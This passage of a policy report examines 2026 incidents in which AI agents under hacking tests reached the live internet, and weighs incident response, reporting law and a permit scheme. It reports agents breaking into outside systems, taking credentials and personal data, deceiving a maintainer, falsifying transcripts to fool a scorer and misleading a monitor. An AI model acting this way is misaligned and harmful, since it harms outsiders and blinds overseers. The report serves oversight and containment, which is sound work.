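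Disconnecting a machine from the network is usually better than switching it off, because switching it off erases its working memory. Once the machine is disconnected, staff can copy its memory, disks and logs. Starting every run on a clean machine is good practice, but the cleaning can destroy this evidence. GQ automatically restored inactive machines to a clean state, and DETER's plan called for wiping disks after an experiment. An evaluator that does the same needs a way to suspend the wiping after an alert, and should keep its logs off the machines it wipes.

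The logs also have to be kept where the agent cannot alter them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. Rein argues that evaluators should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the tools that record it as they would any other critical security system. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

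A transcript can mislead even when the agent hasn't tampered with it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A network log from the gateway would have shown connections to real addresses, regardless of the model's reasoning.

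Anthropic's second search relied more on this kind of evidence. In the July scan, AI agents had searched the transcripts, and staff came across the set they missed only while gathering material for METR. The wider second search began with a pass that looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the roughly 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. That pass left out the other 98%, so the result depends heavily on how well it recognised a connection.

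Stopping only the run that caused alarm may not be enough. AISI stopped all related evaluations, which was sensible because its agents had left accounts and instructions that later agents used. OpenAI's incident was harder to stop. METR doesn't know why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Redwood Research notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued past 13 July.

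Restarting a run too soon can undo the work, and LASST alleges that this happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. Before a run restarts, somebody should be able to explain how the agents got out and show that the same route no longer works.

### Telling victims and cleaning up

The evaluator needs to tell victims about the incident before they read about it in the news. A useful notice lists the systems the agent entered and when, the addresses it used, what it copied or changed, and the passwords and keys the victims should replace. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details of this kind.

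Speed matters most when an agent has taken credentials, because they keep working until someone revokes them. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and told the victims on the following Monday. That delay was short compared with the months before it, but a victim with exposed passwords would probably have preferred to be told on Saturday.

The evaluator also has to tell the developer whose model it was testing. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, according to OpenAI. The developer may have the same model running elsewhere, so it needs at least a brief warning on the first day, even if the evaluator doesn't yet know exactly what happened.

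Anything an agent leaves on outside systems stays there after its run ends. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted. GPT-5.6 Sol had also registered accounts with outside companies that provide address lookups and network tunnels. An evaluator needs a list of every account, message, file and piece of code that its agents left behind. It should copy each item before deleting it and let the system's owner decide when to delete it, since the owner may also want the evidence.

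The evaluator's logs, which investigators need, may also contain strangers' personal data, because Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk. The evaluator can restrict access to the logs, agree with the victim how long to keep them, and delete the personal data when the investigation ends.

Publishing everything could expose the victims again. Anthropic planned to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack, but held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Early accounts are also often wrong. By September Anthropic had added a fourth incident and withdrawn much of its explanation for the first three. Publishing in July was still right because it let other developers check their own tests, but an early account should separate what is in the logs from what the company thinks the model intended.

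### Which reports the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified as a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

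Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The 2026 tests caused no such harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

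Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about the evaluation was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for reporting became stronger in August, when METR published its finding that some agents had falsified their transcripts. However, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which OpenAI could argue is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and almost any advance in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat.

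The other 2026 cases fit even less well. AISI's agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, not the model's developer. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it did, so its incidents don't seem to meet the deception condition. The duty also applies only to developers, so it would not cover AISI or Irregular.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing credentials or copying code doesn't clearly meet this test, but downloading users' personal data in bulk might, because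 EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

The AI Act also generally excludes the testing of models before they reach the market, unless it takes place in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Irregular's tests were supposed to be simulated but were connected to the real internet, so it is hard to say whether the exclusion covers them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, but a company could argue that the duty to report never arose.

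Ordinary breach law requires whoever holds the data, here the victim, to report the breach. Under the EU's data protection rules, an organisation must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. California requires businesses to tell affected residents within 30 days, but only if the breach involves listed kinds of data, such as a name with a social security number or a login with its password. The employee names, birth dates and addresses in the state's complaint against OpenAI might not be among the listed kinds.

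These deadlines start when the victim finds out, so the two organisations that had noticed nothing could not report anything until Anthropic told them. None of the laws discussed here clearly requires an evaluator to tell a third party that its agent broke in, so the victim's duty to report may depend on whether the evaluator chooses to tell it.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report any incident that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a high-risk field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. To limit the burden, they would let developers send a short notice first and a fuller account later, and cover less urgent incidents in periodic reports. Current state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate and to decide what reports must contain.

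A wider reporting duty need not overwhelm a regulator. METR's May 2026 survey of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and California's complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. An agency could read that many short notices. But the word "unexpected" lets developers decide what they expected. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a program under test enters an outsider's system without permission. It would have covered most of the cases in the table.

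Until then, officials depend mainly on what companies volunteer, on lawsuits and on the press. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Independent investigation

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. It asks developers to log all cases of serious misbehaviour by agents and to have the worst investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

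They would then look for the cause, and might find that a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

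Neither of METR's two agreements with developers clearly provides for everything in the proposal.

| | METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, plus more than 70,000 messages and files | Wide-ranging, including from outside the period of the incidents |
| Running the models involved | All of them | Not the main one | Planned in July |
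| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |
| Training | Searches of training data | Out of scope | Unclear |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |

METR's team could not run the model most important to its investigation, which was a serious gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that research model after the attack. The team could study GPT-5.6 Sol, but Redwood Research estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Securing a model that had just attacked another company was a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI could have let investigators run it under strict safeguards.

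OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It first planned for METR's team to spend two days on site, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps noted in its drafts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records and run experiments. Its private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

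Because OpenAI could redact the report, METR negotiated the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers therefore know roughly how far to trust the findings. But the investigators examined only what the agents did and how they reasoned, so nobody independent has checked how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its fixes will work.

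Anthropic's terms look better. By 9 September it had signed an agreement that covers all four incidents, and METR may extend its investigation if both sides agree. Eight weeks from that date was early November. By early December, METR does not appear to have published findings from this investigation or from the independent review that AISI planned to have it carry out. Either may be taking longer than planned.

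All of this rests on invitations. A developer chooses the investigator, sets the scope and can decline to invite anyone next time.

### Blameless reporting and the victims' claims

Anthropic describes its response as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture". In engineering, a blameless postmortem reviews what went wrong without punishing the people involved, so that they have no reason to hide mistakes. Anthropic applied this by fixing the problems as though it were solely responsible, instead of arguing with Irregular about who was at fault.

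The events of July show how one disclosure can lead to others. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which led Anthropic to start its review two days later. Anthropic notified Irregular on the 27th, and on the 29th Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had not gone public, several victims might still not know that anyone had broken in.

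Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, the companies that share the most get the most scrutiny. California has since used OpenAI's admissions as evidence in its lawsuit against the company. A careful company lawyer might conclude that not searching old transcripts is safer.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. This could work for statistics and for lessons about faulty test environments. It must not replace notifying the victims, who can't claim compensation, or even change the right passwords, unless they know who entered their systems and what was taken.

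US aviation law offers a compromise. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but families can still sue using the facts and their own experts. A similar rule for AI tests could protect an investigator's analysis and the staff who spoke candidly, while leaving the logs available to the people whose systems the agents entered.

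A company that doesn't blame its employees can also still pay for the damage. Anthropic said in July that it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the effects. An evaluator could promise in advance to cover a victim's reasonable clean-up costs even if no one was careless, so that the victim wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence. The bill for most of the 2026 victims would probably be small compared with the cost of the tests, and a large bill would give the evaluator a good reason to check its network connection before the next run.

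## Which authorities can allow or forbid such tests by AI developers today

In the European Union, the United States and Britain, an AI developer can give a hacking agent live internet access for a test without asking any government. Some authorities can later fine or sue the developer, or restrict sales of the model, but it is often unclear whether their powers cover an unreleased model.

Lawmakers have mostly written AI rules to govern the release of models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, so many of the benefits and risks will arise first inside those companies. Some newer rules cover internal use, such as having a model write the company's software. They may not cover sending a model to a contractor for a hacking test, because the company is still finding out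 what the model can do.

### The European Union

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act therefore requires dangerous tests but does not require anyone to approve the test environment.

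The Act has an approval procedure for testing AI systems on its "high-risk" list, such as software that ranks job applicants, in real-world conditions. The provider has to submit a plan to a national authority, wait for approval and, in most cases, get informed consent from the people involved. The authority can also suspend the test. Agents that can break into computers are not on the list, so a company may not need this approval to run one on the open internet.

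The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability in the EU, as Soares explains. It can also ask for new safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious concerns. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

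Withdrawal and recall do little about a model that is not yet on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even a company with a model on the market could say it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, and suggests these might include restricting internet access until a company deals with the safety problem. This comes closer to an order to stop a live test than any other power under discussion in Brussels.

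The Commission says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) until its retirement. The Act's text gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat later versions built from the same pre-training run as the same model. On that view, the Act could cover an unreleased version if the developer already sells another version from the same run in Europe.

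Other parts of the Act favour the companies. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also generally excludes testing before release. Real-world testing is an exception to that exclusion, but it means trials of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it complies with the Act. A test of how well a general-purpose model can hack doesn't easily fit that description.

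Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. The Commission's case seems fairly strong for models that share their pre-training with a product on sale, and much weaker for a research model that never leads to one.

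According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on the May test that led to the RubyGems incident. The report would have been required only if the Act applied to that test, so the Commission appears to accept that it did.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds more detailed commitments, and following it is one accepted way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, but the office may not see that report until most of the dangerous tests are over.

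In its first formal requests for information, the AI Office asked how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them quickly.

### California's SB 53

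California's SB 53 applies more clearly to unreleased models. Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

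But SB 53 doesn't require developers to get official approval for a test, and it doesn't let any official order them to stop one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer also has to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment. Anthropic could therefore send an unreleased model to Irregular without having to publish a report.

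*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. This should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. California still has to decide how detailed a company's framework should be.

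A vague framework is harder to violate. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, compares two of the company's frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used internally and commits the company to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of ability in hacking or certain other fields. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The campaign says the newer framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company and omits the commitment to stop development.

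OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the second document. If the campaign's comparison is right, the state can't use SB 53 to enforce OpenAI's clearest promise to halt dangerous development. The state could still argue that the second document includes too little about internal use, which the law requires it to cover. But SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risks, which California defines as far more severe than the harm any of the 2026 tests caused. A developer could fully describe its precautions against a disaster and barely mention the risk that an agent hacks one small company.

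### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

California's and Delaware's attorneys general have separate authority over OpenAI. The company was controlled by a nonprofit and needed their agreement to restructure in October 2025. In return, they obtained 20 concessions. Under these, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

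The nonprofit also has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can demand safeguards and halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said the company had not resisted.

The committee with the power to stop OpenAI is therefore part of OpenAI. The attorneys general can try to hold the company to its promise to maintain the committee, but the agreements, as Not For Private Gain describes them, don't give them a say in individual tests. It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a test, because OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision and the committee's clearest power is over releases.

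On 27 June, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside the company knows whether they told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to help them oversee the company. In September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board.

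These agreements bind only OpenAI, not Anthropic, Google or Irregular. A court could go further by granting the orders that California and Florida are seeking against OpenAI, but those would also apply only to OpenAI, and a state would first have to persuade the court.

### The US federal government

The US federal government has a testing framework, but developers can decline to take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June required the framework and that the White House had completed it by early August. The tests, run before general release, measure how well advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said talks on next steps were under way.

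The framework is aimed at unreleased models, but it doesn't give officials the power to approve or forbid a developer's own tests. It could slightly increase the danger to outsiders, since an agent might get online during each additional hacking assessment. The government could reduce that danger by making secure containment a condition of taking part, though a developer that disliked the condition could withdraw.

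Export controls may give officials stronger indirect powers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that they could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Export controls restrict what companies may send to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They might therefore let the US government stop an American developer from supplying a model to AISI, a foreign government's institute, while leaving a test by an American contractor largely unaffected. Blocking such access would reduce independent testing without making the remaining tests safer.

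### Britain

Britain has no law specifically governing the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Two of the gaps directly concern tests: weak controls on training, containment and the use of models before release, and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

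The committee points out that AISI "is not a regulator". It depends on developers' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or hear about an incident. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, AISI can't make the company act. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

The committee wants enforceable containment controls, so a developer could no longer treat them as a matter of its own policy. The wording of any new law on the power to stop will also matter, because the committee's summary refers to halting *deployment*, which usually means making a model available to users. A power limited to deployment in that sense would not have stopped OpenAI's July test, because an unreleased research model was behind most of the attack.

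The committee also proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This might cover tests better than a rule about releasing models, since an intrusion harms its victim whether or not the model has been released. But if the duty applied only to developers, it would leave out contractors such as Irregular, and AISI itself.

AISI belongs to the government, so ministers can tell it to stop a test without any new law. The developers that supply its models can presumably refuse to supply more. Neither is independent supervision. In July 2026 the institute decided for itself to give its agents open internet access. A future British regulator would need authority over public bodies to review such a decision.

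The government has not yet replied to the committee. It normally has two months, so a response should come by about 18 January 2027. In September, the minister for AI had already told the committee's chair by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which does not commit it to any of them.

Two weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had acknowledged in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI went beyond what their operators intended. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a law based on models' current abilities could easily be out of date before it takes effect.

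*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them, so an evaluator who wanted official approval for a live test would not know whom to ask. The business committee is also examining whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offers enough protection, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). That bill mainly concerns the security of essential services and their suppliers, so it is more likely to help the targets of an escaped agent than to control the test.

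### Australia

Australia is planning an AI regulator, partly because an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, have third parties evaluate their models, and maintain security controls during development and deployment.

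Australia's planned controls during development could cover tests of unreleased models. The government has yet to settle details that would determine whether the controls prevent an unsafe test, such as whether the regulator could inspect a test environment or order a company to disconnect it. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties, but that the government has set no date for introducing the legislation.

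The duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government would have some influence over a test in California if the developer also has Australian customers. It would have little influence over a developer or contractor with no business in Australia, even if that company's agent broke into an Australian hospital.

Australia's earlier plan for AI standards is a poor guide to the new safety duties. *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027* (Sinha and Maguire, 2026) reported in July that the government intended to legislate for national standards early the following year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the unit designing those standards and names requirements on energy and water use by large data centres and on copyright protection for Australian creators. The government might put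 the safety duties in the same bill or a separate one. Meanwhile, its November guidance on secure test environments is only advice.

### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Some providers must pass a security assessment before launching. The rules expressly exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a company does not need that assessment to test a model privately.

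Another Chinese rule, a 2021 regulation on critical infrastructure, is closer to a permit for attacks on live systems. Nobody may run a penetration test on a protected system, such as a power grid's network, without official approval or authorisation from the operator or the department that supervises it. Anyone who tests the basic telecommunications network must first report to the telecoms authority. These requirements apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out the test.

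Such a rule suits a test with a known target, but not a test with open internet access or one that the evaluator wrongly believes is offline. The regulation also protects only infrastructure that the state regards as critical, which would probably exclude most organisations like those that agents entered in 2026.

### The powers compared

The table covers powers specific to AI, along with court orders and China's infrastructure rule. Ordinary hacking laws also apply, but they punish intrusions and don't provide for official approval of a test.

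| Authority and instrument | Status | Approval needed before a live test? | Power to stop a test? | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, under the AI Act | Law | No | Unclear; it can ask for safeguards and restrict sales in the EU | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No | The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable | Yes, for signatories |
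| California, under SB 53 | Law | No | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | Yes, for catastrophic risks from internal use |
| California's and Delaware's attorneys general, under agreements with OpenAI | Commitments by one company | No known requirement | OpenAI's own committee can halt releases; its power over tests is unclear | Yes, the committee oversees development |
| US courts, in the suits by California and Florida | Law; cases pending | No | Possibly, by court order against OpenAI | Possibly |
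| White House testing framework | Voluntary | No | No | Yes, if the developer takes part |
| British ministers, over AISI | Existing control of a government body | Only if ministers require it | Yes, for AISI's own tests | Yes, if developers supply them |
| Commons committee's recommendations | Proposed | Depends on the legislation | Depends on whether the law covers tests as well as deployment | Yes |
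| Australia's planned regulator | Proposed | None announced | Unclear | Probably, through security controls during development |
| China's rules on generative AI | Law | No, unless the test is a public service | No specific power over private tests | No, if the public has no access |
| China's rule on critical infrastructure | Law | Yes, from officials or the operator, for protected systems | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, it applies to any method of attack |

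## What a permit for live-internet AI tests would contain, and the case for and against it

A permit is prior approval from an authority for a named activity, with conditions. Nobody appears to have proposed one for individual AI tests, so its terms have to come from what went wrong in 2026 and from existing rules for malware, cloud services and pathogens. Simpler alternatives include a standard shared by developers and evaluators, accreditation of evaluators by an outside body, or a law forbidding open internet access in hacking tests.

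### Industry work on shared standards

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other AI laboratories within weeks to improve how they run high-risk tests. It also said it would review its own rules for outside tests, including how it identifies the riskier ones and what it expects on isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping tests. Most of these rules would belong in a permit. OpenAI also planned to assess requests to turn on internet access or lower safeguards, so a private company would in effect be issuing permits to everyone who tests its models. OpenAI knows those models best, but it would also be deciding how its own examiners may work.

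Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests securely, with internet access as a main subject, and OpenAI said it would take part. It is unclear whether the paper or the meetings have led to rules that evaluators follow. Irregular has already learned one useful lesson, to recheck each scenario before every run, because somebody may register a domain that matches a fictional company's name long after the scenario's designers checked it.

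Britain's AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The paper sets out the practices that AISI considers most urgent and says they could later inform formal technical standards. It covers AI development in general, and AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

In July 2026 a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first document on best practice in evaluating AI. AISI reported this on 23 July, two days before its own agents began acting outside their scope. Agreeing on how to evaluate a model evidently doesn't ensure that a test is safe for outsiders.

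Others have proposed more formal schemes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set requirements for companies that test AI, particularly for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the companies that meet them. Their main concern is building a trustworthy industry, not containing agents. In 2025, the campaign group ControlAI proposed British licences for advanced AI, though these would not cover individual tests. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.

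The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* comes closest to a list of permit conditions. It is written for senior staff, such as chief information security officers, who authorise hacking tests inside their own organisations, so an organisation that follows it still gives itself permission.

The table compares the four designs. The permit for each test, the legal ban, and the containment rules under accreditation are hypothetical, constructed here for comparison.

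| Design | Issuer | Trigger | Conditions | Sanction | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared industry standard | Developers, evaluators and government institutes together | A hacking test with safeguards reduced | Agreed rules on scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping | Loss of contracts or of access to models | OpenAI and Irregular have promised work towards one |
| Accreditation of evaluators | A national accrediting body | An evaluator wants to run such tests | Regular inspection of staff and test environments | Suspension, after which developers may not supply models | Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for the quality of testing; the containment rules are hypothetical |
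| Permit for each high-risk test | A public regulator | Any such test, including one that is meant to be offline | Those in the worked application below | Refusal, suspension or a fine | Hypothetical; ControlAI's licences are broader |
| Ban on open internet access | A legislature | Any such test | No internet, or a short list of approved destinations | A fine | Hypothetical as a law; OpenAI and AISI have restricted access themselves |

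### Which failures each design would have prevented

Each of the three kinds of failure in 2026 would have called for a different rule.

| Failure | Shared standard | Accreditation | Permit for each test | Ban on open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted access misused, at AISI | Perhaps, if it limited open access | Unlikely | Probably | Yes |
| Mistaken access, at Irregular | Yes, if it required a connection test and Irregular did one | Perhaps, if inspectors tested the final set-up | Yes, if the permit required proof that the test was offline | No |
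| Escape, at OpenAI | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps | No |

A ban is the easiest design to write, and it would have kept AISI's agents from contacting strangers on GitHub. But Irregular believed its tests were offline and OpenAI intended its own to be, so both would have thought they were obeying the ban. The threat of a fine might have made them check more carefully, though it would have worked better with a rule specifying what to check.

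Accreditation does worst in this comparison because an accrediting body would probably have passed all three organisations. An inspector who tested the connection at Irregular might have found the fault, but only if it existed on the day of the visit.

A permit would have required someone outside AISI to read its plan, and that person could have asked what the agents were allowed to do on GitHub. The permit still might not have prevented the incident, because a reviewer who had approved open access for weaker models could have approved it again.

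OpenAI's escape is the hardest case. A reviewer might have noticed that the internal package service offered a way out, but could not have known about the flaw the agents would find in it. A permit could have done more after the first escape. If it had lapsed then, OpenAI would have had to explain the escape to an outsider before running its July tests. The outsider might have accepted a mistaken explanation, but at least the decision would not have been left to a company that wanted the test results.

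The most useful conditions are a connection test before each run and a halt after any escape. An industry standard could include both, and an evaluator could adopt them immediately. The case for a public permit therefore rests on enforcement, because someone has to be able to insist on these checks when a release date is close.

### A worked application

Suppose a contractor wants to test an unreleased model for its developer, with the misuse filters off. The agent's task is to break into a simulated company, and the contractor plans 10,000 runs in 60 hours. It asks for live access to twelve destinations:

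- four registries of software packages
- three sites with technical manuals
- two databases of known vulnerabilities
- a search engine
- a code-hosting platform
- a service that looks up leaked passwords

| Item | What the contractor offers | What the reviewer should require |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Real attackers use all twelve destinations | Evidence of how much each one changes the result, from tests of an earlier model |
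| Scope | The simulated company and the twelve destinations | The simulated company as the only target, and a list of the requests allowed at each destination |
| Proof of containment | A diagram of the network | A log of failed attempts to reach anything else, and the result of an attack on the gateway by the model itself |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts that staff read in office hours | A named person on duty every hour, with the power to cut the connection |
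| Insurance | A general business policy | Cover for outsiders' clean-up costs, without proof of fault |
| Stop rule | Staff stop any run that looks wrong | The gateway stops all runs after one connection outside the list |
| Reporting | A summary with the results | Notice to victims and the developer the same day, to the regulator within 24 hours, and a full account at the end |

The reviewer should start with the destinations, because most of them don't need to be live. The contractor can copy the registries, manuals and vulnerability databases into the test environment, which removes nine of the twelve. It can replace the password service with invented records for the fictional company, because the real service could give the agent real people's working passwords.

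The case for a live connection is stronger for the search engine, because nobody can predict everything an agent will look up. A gateway could pass on the words of each search and return only the text of the results, so the agent never connects to the sites it finds. The search company would have to agree. If each run lasts ten hours, about 1,670 agents will be working at once, more than used the message board at OpenAI. If each agent searched once a minute, the company would receive about 28 searches a second, which it might well treat as an attack if nobody had warned it.

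The reviewer should refuse this application because it gives the agent access to the code-hosting platform, where the gateway may not be able to tell a download from an attack on a stranger's project. Once the agent reaches the platform, strangers are safe only if it does not attack them. A reviewer should reject any application in which the model's own restraint is the last protection, however valuable the results would be. AISI's July tests would have been rejected for this reason. The contractor here can remove the platform, supply copies of the tools and apply again.

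The revised application still needs proof that the gateway works. The best available attacker is probably the model under test, so the contractor should let it attack a copy of the gateway that has no route to the internet. It should have at least as much computing power for this as each agent will have in the real test. AISI found that raising the limits on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a gateway that withstands a short attack with little computing power may fail in a longer one. In April AISI also reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite the institute's initial precautions. An agent could use such details to deceive the people running the test, so the reviewer should ask what the test machine reveals about them.

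Before anything goes live, the contractor should run 100 agents with all outgoing traffic diverted to dummy servers, as GQ did with new malware. Staff can then see what the agents tried to do without exposing anyone. If one run in twelve led to an attack on outsiders, as at AISI, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about one in 5,000. But if the rate were as low as in Anthropic's July review, the trial would miss the problem more than 99% of the time. Even after 100 clean runs, the true rate could plausibly be just under 3%, or nearly 300 affected runs in 10,000. The trial can therefore show that a model or a prompt is too dangerous to connect, but a clean result wouldn't be enough evidence to go without the gateway.

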